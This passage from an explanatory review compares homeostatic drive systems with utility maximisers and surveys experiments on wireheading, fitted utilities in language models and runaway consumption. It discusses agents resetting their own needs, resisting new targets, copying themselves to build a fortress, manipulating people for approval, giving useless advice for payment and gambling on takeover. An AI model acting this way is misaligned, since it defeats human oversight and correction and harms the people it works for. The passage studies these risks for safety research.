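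They also claim that maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of drives. Their proof covers only paths that end at the set point, where D_T is zero and the last term vanishes. The equivalence also holds for an agent that runs forever with a bounded drive, because γᵀ⁻¹ shrinks the last term towards zero.

Rewarding an agent for reducing its drive can fail to minimise the discounted sum of drives when an episode ends at a fixed time. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the drive starts at 1 and there are two steps. If the drive falls to 0 and then rises to 0.5, the total discounted reward is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it stays at 1 and then falls to 0, the total is 0.9. Waiting earns more, although the discounted sum of drives is 1 for waiting and only 0.45 for early relief. A designer who trains an agent in short episodes may therefore teach it to have a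 low drive at the end of each episode instead of throughout.

### Bounded drives as a safety measure

Many arguments about dangerous AI concern agents with open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), Pihlakas and Pyykkö argue that bounded goals lower the stakes and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of reward per paperclip, without limit. It can make 100 paperclips safely or take a 1% chance of seizing enough factories to make a million. The gamble is worth 10,000 units of reward on average, so the agent takes it. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips chooses the safe option, because the gamble can only give it a worse result.

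*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) gives a simple formula for such goals. Each quantity's penalty is its squared distance from its target, multiplied by a weight, and the penalties are added up. With a target of 100 paperclips and a weight of 1, making 200 carries a penalty of 10,000, the same as making none. The score depends on the deviation itself, whereas homeostatic reward depends on the change in deviation, but this score also has a maximum, which is zero.

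Squaring the deviations also discourages an agent from neglecting one need to perfect another. Two deviations of 5 give a total penalty of 50, while deviations of 10 and 0 give 100. Pihlakas expects an agent whose needs are all near their targets to rest instead of looking for further improvements.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö turned these ideas into eight main test environments on small grids. In one, an agent has to keep its food and drink within limits while collecting gold coins. The gold has no upper limit, so an agent that adds up its scores might let a large number of coins make up for thirst. They recommend diminishing returns for goals like gold, and penalties that rise steeply the further a safety need is from being met.

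Pihlakas also expects these agents to accept new targets from people, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If an agent with a target of 100 paperclips judges a proposed change to 200 by its present target, it has a reason to resist, because the change would lead to a penalty of 10,000. Pihlakas proposes designing the agent to expect its targets to change, but concedes that the details still need work and testing.

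### What the bound leaves out

Capping an agent's reward doesn't limit the effort it will put into making that reward more certain. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips, has them in a bin, and is 99.99% sure they will stay there. It can still gain a little by building a fortress around the bin to raise that probability to 99.9999%. A maximiser that cares about nothing else and loses nothing by building the fortress will build it.

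A commenter on Pihlakas's essay considered an agent that also dislikes effort. Such an agent might find the fortress too much trouble to build itself, but it could rent a server, copy its own program there, delete the part that makes the copy lazy and have the copy build it. Giving the agent other needs does not obviously help, because it could attend to those while the copy worked.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and described homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for safety. He denied that making the copy would have no consequences for the original, since the original would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He also argued that a well-made copy would inherit all the original's needs, so it would stop building once the walls began to harm something else it cared about. This works only if one of the agent's needs responds to the harm. If the fortress uses up a town's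 water supply and the agent has no need that responds to other people's water, its other needs give it no reason to stop.

Recurring needs give an agent another reason to secure supplies. An agent that will be hungry every day can reduce its future drives by hoarding food and guarding it. Discounting makes distant hunger matter less, but an agent that discounts only slightly might still plan far ahead. Pihlakas acknowledges that a goal can be bounded at each moment but unbounded over time.

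The ceiling also rises with the starting drive, so an agent whose drive is very high can gain a lot from extreme actions. Pihlakas describes a related case, in which a need that the agent can never satisfy would keep taking up all its attention. He proposes that the agent abandon such a goal, but it would then need a rule for deciding when to give up.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

Agents may also satisfy their drives without doing what the drives were meant to encourage, for instance by changing the readings that the reward depends on. Researchers call tampering with one's own reward wireheading. A ceiling on reward limits how much an agent can gain this way, and Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether that limit makes wireheading harmless.

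Metoyer used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees a square of 7 by 7 cells and has seven actions. It earns a task reward of up to 1 for finishing, and the reward is larger the sooner it finishes.

Each agent also has three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, which all start at 0.5 and grow a little at every step. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode reduces the need to explore by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door can remove the corresponding need. The total drive is the sum of the squared needs. It starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so an agent can earn at most 0.75 from relieving its needs.

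In half of the main comparison, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action into a reset that sets all three needs to zero. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, over two million steps per run. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience. Each need grew by 1/160 per step under slow growth and by 1/40 under fast growth.

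| Task and setting | Runs solved without reset | Runs solved with reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow growth, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow growth, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast growth, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast growth, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow growth | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer had expected the reset to reduce success in KeyCorridor too, but predicted that about 6 of the 20 runs would still succeed.

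The agents' choices stayed close to random, rather than settling into constant presses of the reset. They pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, while a random agent would press it on 14%. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward for relieving them.

### Solving the task would have paid more

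Unlike in most earlier research on tampering, the exploit here was not the best policy under the reward the agent was learning from. An agent that fails the task gets no task reward, so it can earn at most 0.75 in total. An agent that resets its needs once at the start gets 0.75 immediately and can then solve the task. If it reaches the goal on step 18, it earns a task reward of about 0.97, which is worth about 0.82 after discounting. This brings its total to about 1.57, minus a little for the growth of its needs on the way.

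Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each world by finding the shortest solution and replaying it with the needs included. On every layout and at every growth rate used in training, at least one solution earned more than 0.75. At the growth rates where agents had the reset, the best solutions earned at least 1.46 and used the reset once or twice. The failing DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

Metoyer made these checks after the experiments. The checks assume an agent that can see the whole layout, which the trained agents could not. The agents' limited view is unlikely to explain the failures, though, because agents with the same view succeeded in most runs when they had no reset. Someone who assumed that training would produce an agent that maximised the reward function would have predicted success in DoorKey and been wrong in 78 of 80 runs.

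The same needs helped when the agents could not reset them. In DoorKey with normalisation, agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to 20 of 20, but also letting the agents reset those needs lowered it to 1 of 20.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a small price from the agent's reward for every press, using DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation.

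| Price per press | Runs solved | Typical episode length | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 for using the reset was enough to make the agents do the task in every run, but they learned more slowly than agents without a reset, and seven of the twenty still pressed it at least once per episode. Metoyer had predicted that only about three runs would succeed at this penalty. In a simplified version of the world, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the recovery occurred somewhere between a penalty just below that threshold and 0.1, which is well above it.

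Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which may keep its needs low enough to earn nearly the whole 0.75. It would then have little left to learn about its needs except when to press. The agent gets relief constantly, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare and may be lost among the other signals. Consistent with this, all but one of the 80 DoorKey runs reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but few of the agents learned to return to it.

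### Collecting the same relief again and again

Some agents without a reset failed in another way. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. In DoorKey with normalisation, none of the 20 runs at slow growth ended this way, but 9 of 20 did at a growth of 1/40 per step and 18 of 20 at 1/30. No run ended this way without normalisation or in KeyCorridor.

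This did not increase the agents' reward either. Their needs to explore and to open rose almost to their maximum, and their total reward from needs fell below −1. Some agents learned to repeat the pick-up even though the ceiling had removed the incentive. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every pick-up, which has no ceiling, repeating the pick-up did increase reward, and agents in all 20 runs picked things up about 297 times per episode and earned a total bonus of about 77.

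Metoyer wrote down hypotheses before each main round of experiments, and the results did not support 9 of the 23. A formula for predicting how often agents would repeat pick-ups failed, as did the prediction that returning needs would make agents learn faster. The collapse with a free reset is much better supported, since it appeared in both tasks and in every DoorKey setting. But Metoyer tested only one learning algorithm and barely varied its settings. Changing how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour might matter a great deal for agents whose choices stayed nearly random.

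### Byrnes's social drives

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, and leave social rewards to future work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers what social drives a programmer should give to a "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical machine that learns as the human brain does and matches or exceeds human intelligence. Byrnes assumes that someone has already built one, that it ruthlessly pursues its reward, and that competitors are at most a year or two behind.

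Programmers could write any reward function they liked for a learning agent. Byrnes treats human innate drives as the brain's reward function and proposes adapting two of them for AI. Sympathy Reward is positive when the AI thinks of a friend feeling pleasure and negative when it thinks of a friend feeling displeasure. Approval Reward works the same way, but applies when the friend is thinking about the AI. People also have drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to provoke enemies. Byrnes would leave these out by having the program treat everyone as a friend.

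Neither Sympathy Reward nor Approval Reward has a set point, so the ceiling on homeostatic reward does not apply to them. Byrnes expects that an AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by leading the AI to take pride in being honest, following norms and respecting what people want.

The programmers would write the reward function and choose whose approval counts. They would also supply detectors for human faces and speech, so that the AI would sympathise with people. Everything else would come from learning, including the AI's understanding of the world, its self-image and the virtues it takes pride in.

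The AI's concept of an emotion is the hardest part to place, because the reward function must detect when the AI is thinking about someone's pleasure. Byrnes doubts that anyone could write such concepts by hand, since they depend on so many links to sights, sounds and situations. He leans towards letting the AI form them by watching people, for example in videos, and having programmers find and label them inside the trained system. Alternatively, the AI might have human-like emotions and use them to recognise emotions in people.

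Byrnes describes two ways such an AI could come to value honesty. It might learn that people it admires approve of honesty, but it could just as easily learn to seem honest. Byrnes prefers the second way, which starts from an innate dislike of confusion. A person who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers and become proud of knowing about wine. Similarly, an AI that enjoys understanding things might admire people who explain them clearly and become proud of telling the truth. His favoured plan is to have such an AI study the danger from other advanced AI systems and discuss the options with people. He says, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less.

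Byrnes concedes several problems. The AI might care about too few beings and ignore human welfare, or care about too many and use resources to make teddy bears happy. Its honesty might depend on a fear of being caught, which would disappear once it was far more powerful than people. If it wanted approval for its own sake, it might brainwash people into admiring it, which would tamper with its reward through their minds. Its desire to produce pleasure might also wear down its respect for norms. Byrnes argues that there must be a strength of Sympathy Reward that is enough to matter without overwhelming everything else, but he does not know what it is.

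Programmers must also decide how long to keep training the AI's reactions. If they go on updating the reactions from examples labelled good or bad, the AI will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unattractive, but leans towards continuing to update the reactions because human values already change in this way.

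A commenter on Byrnes's essay preferred an AI whose utility levels off, as William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose in *Risk-Averse AIs*. Suppose a sure payment of $500 gives the AI 90% of its maximum utility. It would take the money rather than attempt a takeover with an even chance of success, which has an expected utility of 50% of the maximum.

Byrnes replied that the same preference for a safe payment could corrupt the AI's advice. Suppose people pay the AI $500 for any plan that sounds good, but have only a 40% chance of accepting an honest plan for stopping a rogue AI. The honest plan has an expected utility of 36%, and a pleasant but useless one has 90%. The AI would therefore offer the useless plan and collect its $500 before the rogue AI arrived.

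## Fitted utilities and actual behaviour in language models

Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with further training, without writing in a utility function or a drive such as a need to recharge. Whatever determines the model's choices is spread over billions of numbers. Researchers have therefore studied language models much as psychologists study pigeons, by giving them choices, describing the pattern in what they choose and checking whether that description predicts new choices.

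### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first, and recorded how often each option won.

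They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the results. This gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², as if its utility fluctuated from one question to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0 and about 84% at 1. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and a houseplant 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.8), so the model should choose the parrot about 79% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as it can.

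Fitted utilities can match a language model's choices poorly. For example, no set of average utilities can reproduce circular preferences. Checking the formula's accuracy on choices left out of the fitting therefore tests how consistent the model's preferences are.

Larger models had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with a quarter if the answers were random. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, as expected utility requires. This held even when the question stated no probabilities. For example, the fitted utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average over the individual candidates.

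Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Those for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. If utilities like these determined what a model does, its developers would urgently need to change them.

But the experiment mostly recorded choices between sentences. It also treated decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, although forced choices can hide gaps in those preferences. In one test, the models could freely answer questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, whereas an explicit maximiser with those utilities would have named it every time.

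### Strengthening one of the options

If each outcome has one stable utility, improving an option should not make a model choose it less often. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection. For each statement, they had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a new medicine, for instance, might run from slight relief of symptoms to a complete cure. They kept the 100 ladders whose order a second language model could reliably recover.

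Each step then competed against 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a given statement if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. A ladder with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90% would fail, because the fifth step wins less often than the fourth.

On average, 59.5% of these sequences passed. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, which lets a model write out its thinking before answering. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they could usually tell which version was better even though their choices against other statements did not always reflect it.

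The test is strict, because one different answer out of twenty can make a sequence fail. Even a Thurstonian model allows some falls in win rate if the improved statement has a larger variance as well as a higher average. The closest sequence without falls still accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. A utility function is therefore a fair approximation to these choices, but it gets many of the finer comparisons wrong.

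The approximation is better for some subjects than others. Models with reasoning passed 89% of the time on ladders about lives and species and 39% of the time on those about personal freedom. Size did not clearly help, since GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% in GLM-4.5.

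These failures count against a drive system with fixed weights as much as against a single utility function. A drive system that adds up weighted features would pass the test, because strengthening a feature with a positive weight always raises the total.

### Testing the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For Completeness, they asked models to choose between options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then asked again with the options swapped, and counted a violation if the answer changed. For Transitivity, they used sets of three options, including moral choices about lying to save a life.

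The Continuity test compared a sure $20 with a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent chooser should switch from the sure money to the gamble and never switch back. The Independence test mixed each of two options with the same third option and checked whether the preference between the original two stayed the same.

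Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often. However, the prompts for Continuity and Independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A high score on those two axioms therefore shows that a model can follow that instruction and do the arithmetic, but gives little evidence about any preferences of its own.

Tak and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices by inducing emotions, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Suppose the choice is between a sure $50 and a 60% chance of $96, which is worth $57.60 on average. With reasoning on and no induced emotion, the model generally took whichever option was worth more on average. When the prompt told it to act like a frightened person, it almost never gambled. When the prompt described anger, it sometimes gambled even when the sure amount was worth more.

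The payoffs and probabilities were the same in each case, so no single utility function over money fits all these choices. Like the lamp above the delivery robot's charger, the emotional prompt changed the choice without changing the outcomes. But in its written reasoning, the model often treated the emotion as a request from the user. A maximiser that valued doing what users ask would also stop gambling if a user asked it to act frightened.

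Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices made without any reasoning. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and answered with a single letter. A language model scores every possible next word or symbol and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each option's utility and picking the option with the highest total.

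The proof applies to any model that samples its output this way, just as Shah's construction applies to any policy, so it is not evidence of stable preferences. Evidence of stable preferences would be scores that stay consistent when the choices change, and in some respects they did. Of two portfolios, every model favoured the one with the higher return and lower risk, and scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1.

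The models had more trouble when an irrelevant option was added. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others and measured whether the odds between the original two changed. On their index, 1 means no change. If a model favoured A over B by 2 to 1 and the third option changed this to 6 to 1, the index would be 0.5. The models' averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Their preferences between the original two depended on what else was available, much like those of the animal that divided its hunger among the foods in view.

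When the two portfolios were identical, most models put nearly all the probability on one of the two letters. This bias could decide the choice between two portfolios that are almost equally good. For most of their other tests, Buchanan and Foster cancelled it by presenting each pair in both orders and taking half the difference. The high consistency scores therefore describe a model's corrected preferences, while a customer who asks only once gets an answer that includes the bias.

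They could still summarise each model's attitude to risk with one number:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. For example, a safer portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one 10% and 30%. With a β of 0.003, as for Qwen 3 (8B), the safer portfolio scores about 4.6 and the riskier one about 7.0, so the riskier one ranks higher. With a β of 0.011, as for Ministral 3, the scores are about 3.6 and −1.0, so the safer one ranks higher. All twelve models had a positive β.

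Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two target values of β, and its choices closely matched them. So for a narrow class of decisions, developers can make a language model choose much as a maximiser with a known utility function would. The result doesn't show how the model will behave when it has to act instead of picking a letter.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

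A maximiser should do more to bring about the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do this for outcomes with higher fitted utilities. They first fitted utilities in the usual way for seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting government policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting, and no model scored below 88.9% on any kind of outcome.

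The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, Zhou and Ackerman took one outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

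Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. They read every pair in both orders and decided by majority vote. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie, and Zhou and Ackerman left these out of the win rates. They also ran comparisons in which they changed a different part of the prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for text from first prompt |
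|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Adds a plea for the best possible work | No plea | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | Winning funds nothing | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort did so in 25. The plea made the reports on failures about 66 words longer on average and improved features such as the depth of argument in essays. The preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on any such feature.

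Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce more wins, as they should have if the gap had been too small. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models were not already working at their limit, because the plea for effort produced better work than a standard prompt, while the preferred outcomes did not. Letting the models reason before writing essays also made no difference.

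They conclude that a coherent ranking in a choice task is not evidence that the ranking motivates the model elsewhere. An explicit maximiser that believed the offer should have tried harder, because better work would raise its chance of getting the preferred outcome. But changing the consequence had no detectable effect, while changing the wording and keeping the same prize had a large one. A drive system would produce this pattern if the plea were a strong cue, but so would a program that simply follows instructions.

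The offers were hypothetical, however, and a model might not have believed them. If it thought a sponsor was very unlikely to pay, the two outcomes would have had nearly equal expected utility, giving it little reason to work harder for one of them. Disbelief can't fully explain the results if the models wrote worse texts for harmful causes to avoid funding them. But they may have been reacting to the harmful words instead, since Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

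The changed-consequence test could distinguish between these explanations. In the changed prompt, the sponsor would fund the harmful cause only if the model's entry lost. A model acting to prevent the harm would then write as well as it could, while one reacting to the words would still write badly. Zhou and Ackerman did not run this version.

Text quality is only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference may therefore influence which option a model recommends without influencing how well it does a task. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost, so their result may not hold for those.

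### Keeping two quantities near a target

A homeostatic task tests behaviour over many steps, and both designs should handle it well. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave such a task to two small models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest version, the model had to keep the level of one quantity near a target. At each step it chose how much to consume, which raised the level, and a random change then moved the level up or down. The model could not lower the level itself, but the random changes tended to bring it down if the model waited.

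The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed and lost 10 points for each unit of deviation whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target. It received these two scores separately, along with the full history of the run. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage, waiting when the level was too high and consuming when it was too low.

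When language models had to keep two independent quantities near their targets, they often lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, then began consuming the second at almost every step, whatever its level. The second quantity finished 227 units above its target. In another run, the model's consumption of the second quantity grew from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99, with a few interruptions. That quantity finished 10,978 units above its target, while the first finished 3 units from its own.

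The model was not maximising its total score, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare its behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser, an agent that pursues one measure without limit. Near the end of the worst run, it gained 325 points for consuming 325 units and lost more than 100,000 points for the deviation. An explicit maximiser using those scores would have stopped consuming. A drive system that consumed just enough to make up each deficit would also have stopped, because a quantity above its target creates no need.

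The models also failed at a task where more was always better but each extra unit was worth less than the last. They had 10 units per step to divide between two totals, which began at 110 and 120, and they lost points when the totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all its units into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance in the instructions improved results, but some runs still failed.

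One possible explanation is that the models were continuing the pattern of their own recent answers. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and after several steps their own answers may be the most obvious pattern in the history. A model that has just consumed 20, 25 and 30 may choose 35 because it continues the sequence, whatever the level is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest this and other explanations, such as a default towards maximising under uncertainty, but they did not test them against each other.

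They also give no overall failure rates and show the clearest failures in detail, so their results do not show how common the problem was. Far more capable models now exist and may not have it. The runs do show that a model can understand a target, meet it for dozens of steps and then behave unlike either design.

### Evidence from inside the models

The emotional prompts, irrelevant portfolios and pleas for effort all changed models' behaviour without changing the value of the outcomes. This is evidence against a single utility function that governs everything a model does, but not evidence that the model contains drives, because many programs without internal needs also respond to cues. For example, a program that always repeated its last answer would depend heavily on its context.

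Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models using linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. In the largest models, the probes' estimates explained choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The information is therefore present, but that doesn't mean the model uses it to decide what to do, since the simulated pigeon kept pecking even though it had learned the right value for each action.

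Tak and colleagues came closer to testing what an internal state does by adding patterns associated with particular emotions directly to the models' internal activity, as well as using emotional prompts. Adding the fear pattern to Qwen3-4B made it gamble less but, unlike the frightening prompt, left it sensitive to how good the gamble was. The added patterns had more gradual and less reliable effects than the prompts.

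A fear pattern that discourages gambling is like a drive in that strengthening it gives some actions a higher priority. But Tak and colleagues set its strength themselves, whereas a drive in the sense used here must grow in response to a need and shrink once the model's actions have met it. A researcher could look for such a variable by checking whether anything inside a model playing the two-quantity task rose with each deficit, increased consumption and fell as the level recovered.

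## Whether hand-built drives are easier to predict

Researchers can read the needs, cues and weights in the program of a hand-built drive system, because a designer put them there, whereas they have to search a language model for anything that resembles a drive. Whether being able to read these makes a drive system easier to predict than a maximiser depends on what one wants to predict, because an agent can be easy to predict in one respect and hard in another. One might want to predict its next action, the eventual outcome of its actions, its behaviour in untested situations, or its behaviour after it has changed its own program.

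### The next action

Anyone who can read the delivery robot's program can work out its next action on paper, even without exact sensor readings. With the original weights, the robot's pressure to deliver is 0.45 and its pressure to charge is 0.6 times the charger's cue, so it delivers first whenever the cue is below 0.75. An engineer who knows only that the cue is between 0.4 and 0.6 can be certain that the robot will deliver first.

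The explicit maximiser's utility function is just as easy to read, since it consists of only three numbers. But the robot's choice also depends on whether the probability it assigns to going flat is above or below about 2.7%. The engineer can look up this probability if the robot takes it from a short table, but may have to run the program to find it if the robot uses a large learned model of the city.

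Planning several steps ahead makes an agent's calculations even harder to follow. Tyrrell's animal had 35 actions, so there were about 2.8 million billion possible sequences of ten actions. Even a planner that examined only a tiny fraction of them would do more arithmetic than a person could follow, while a drive system makes one short calculation per step.

For either design, an engineer with a copy of the program and its inputs could run it and see what it does, unless it chooses at random. With hand-built drives, the engineer can also see why the agent chose an action and what would have changed the choice. This advantage shrinks as the design grows, since few people could follow a free-flow hierarchy with 264 weights by eye. It also shrinks when the program has a memory, because the engineer then needs to know what the agent was doing before.

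For someone who can read the program, a small set of hand-built drives makes the next action easier to predict than a planner does. This claim is strongly supported because it follows from what the two programs compute. The size of the advantage is unknown because Tyrrell and Bryson measured how well their animals performed, not how well people could predict their actions.

### The outcome without the moves

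Yudkowsky has pointed out that an observer can often predict where an agent will end up without being able to predict any of its steps. In one of his examples, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster. A weak player watching the game can't guess Kasparov's moves but can predict that he will win. In another, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but confidently expects to arrive. The visitor would expect the same if the friend lived in another part of the city, even though every turn would be different.

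This kind of prediction requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and that it can achieve it. A written utility function specifies the goal. A customer who doesn't know the route can still expect the parcel to arrive if they know that the maximising robot values deliveries and has a good model of the city.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the same is true of a thermostat. If someone sets it to 20°C, an observer can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A thermostat compares a reading with a set point and computes no expected utilities. Many drives work the same way, so an observer could also predict that a robot with a battery drive and a nearby charger will stay charged.

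The thermostat regulates only one variable, and its heater acts on that variable directly. When an agent has several drives, their set points are a much poorer guide to the outcome. An agent that stalls in front of a hazard, or dithers between food and water, ends up in a condition that none of its drives favours. To predict this, an observer has to work out how the drives interact, because understanding each one separately may not be enough.

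Suppose a simulated animal has two alarms for predators, one triggered by movement and one by noise, and the designer can make each sensitive or insensitive. If both are sensitive, the animal spends its life hiding. If neither is, a predator soon eats it. The table shows how often the animal mates for each combination of settings.

| | Noise alarm sensitive | Noise alarm insensitive |
|---|---|---|
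| Movement alarm sensitive | 2 | 8 |
| Movement alarm insensitive | 8 | 2 |

The average is 5 whether the movement alarm is sensitive or insensitive, and the same holds for the noise alarm. An analyst who studied one alarm at a time would conclude that neither mattered. With two alarms, a table of all the combinations solves the problem, but regression failed on Bryson's six interacting thresholds, and she had to pick their values by running thousands of trials. Although every threshold in her program was readable, its effect on the animal's success was unpredictable.

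Predictions from a well-defined utility function can also be wrong, because the agent may not be maximising the function the observer has in mind. When Metoyer's agents could reset their needs without penalty, they nearly always failed tasks that their reward function favoured completing. Zhou and Ackerman found that language models did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly in a choice task.

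The outcomes of a competent explicit maximiser with a known goal are easier to predict than those of a system of several competing drives. The evidence is good in settings like chess, where the rules fix the goal and the player has a long record. It is much weaker for a trained agent, because an engineer can read the reward function but has to guess what the agent learned from it.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

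Bostrom describes three ways of predicting what a highly intelligent agent will do. If its designers were competent, one can predict that it will pursue the goal they gave it. If it was copied from a person's brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. Even if its goal is unknown, one can predict that it will pursue whatever is useful for almost any goal, such as continuing to exist. Bostrom argues that this last method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what is useful to them.

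The same idea underlies Omohundro's predictions about self-protection and resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examined how much one can predict from it about an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can still bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, no maximiser does worse by choosing the first. Survival usually has this advantage over death, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the outcome its death would have brought.

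Most choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. The table gives the expected utility of each option for an agent that is happy with every outcome but one, and for an agent that is happy with only one.

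| | Three good outcomes, one bad | One good outcome, three bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to a half | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent rules out the bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent promotes the good one. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is cannot predict which option it will take. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict agents' choices when the observer knows so little about their goals.

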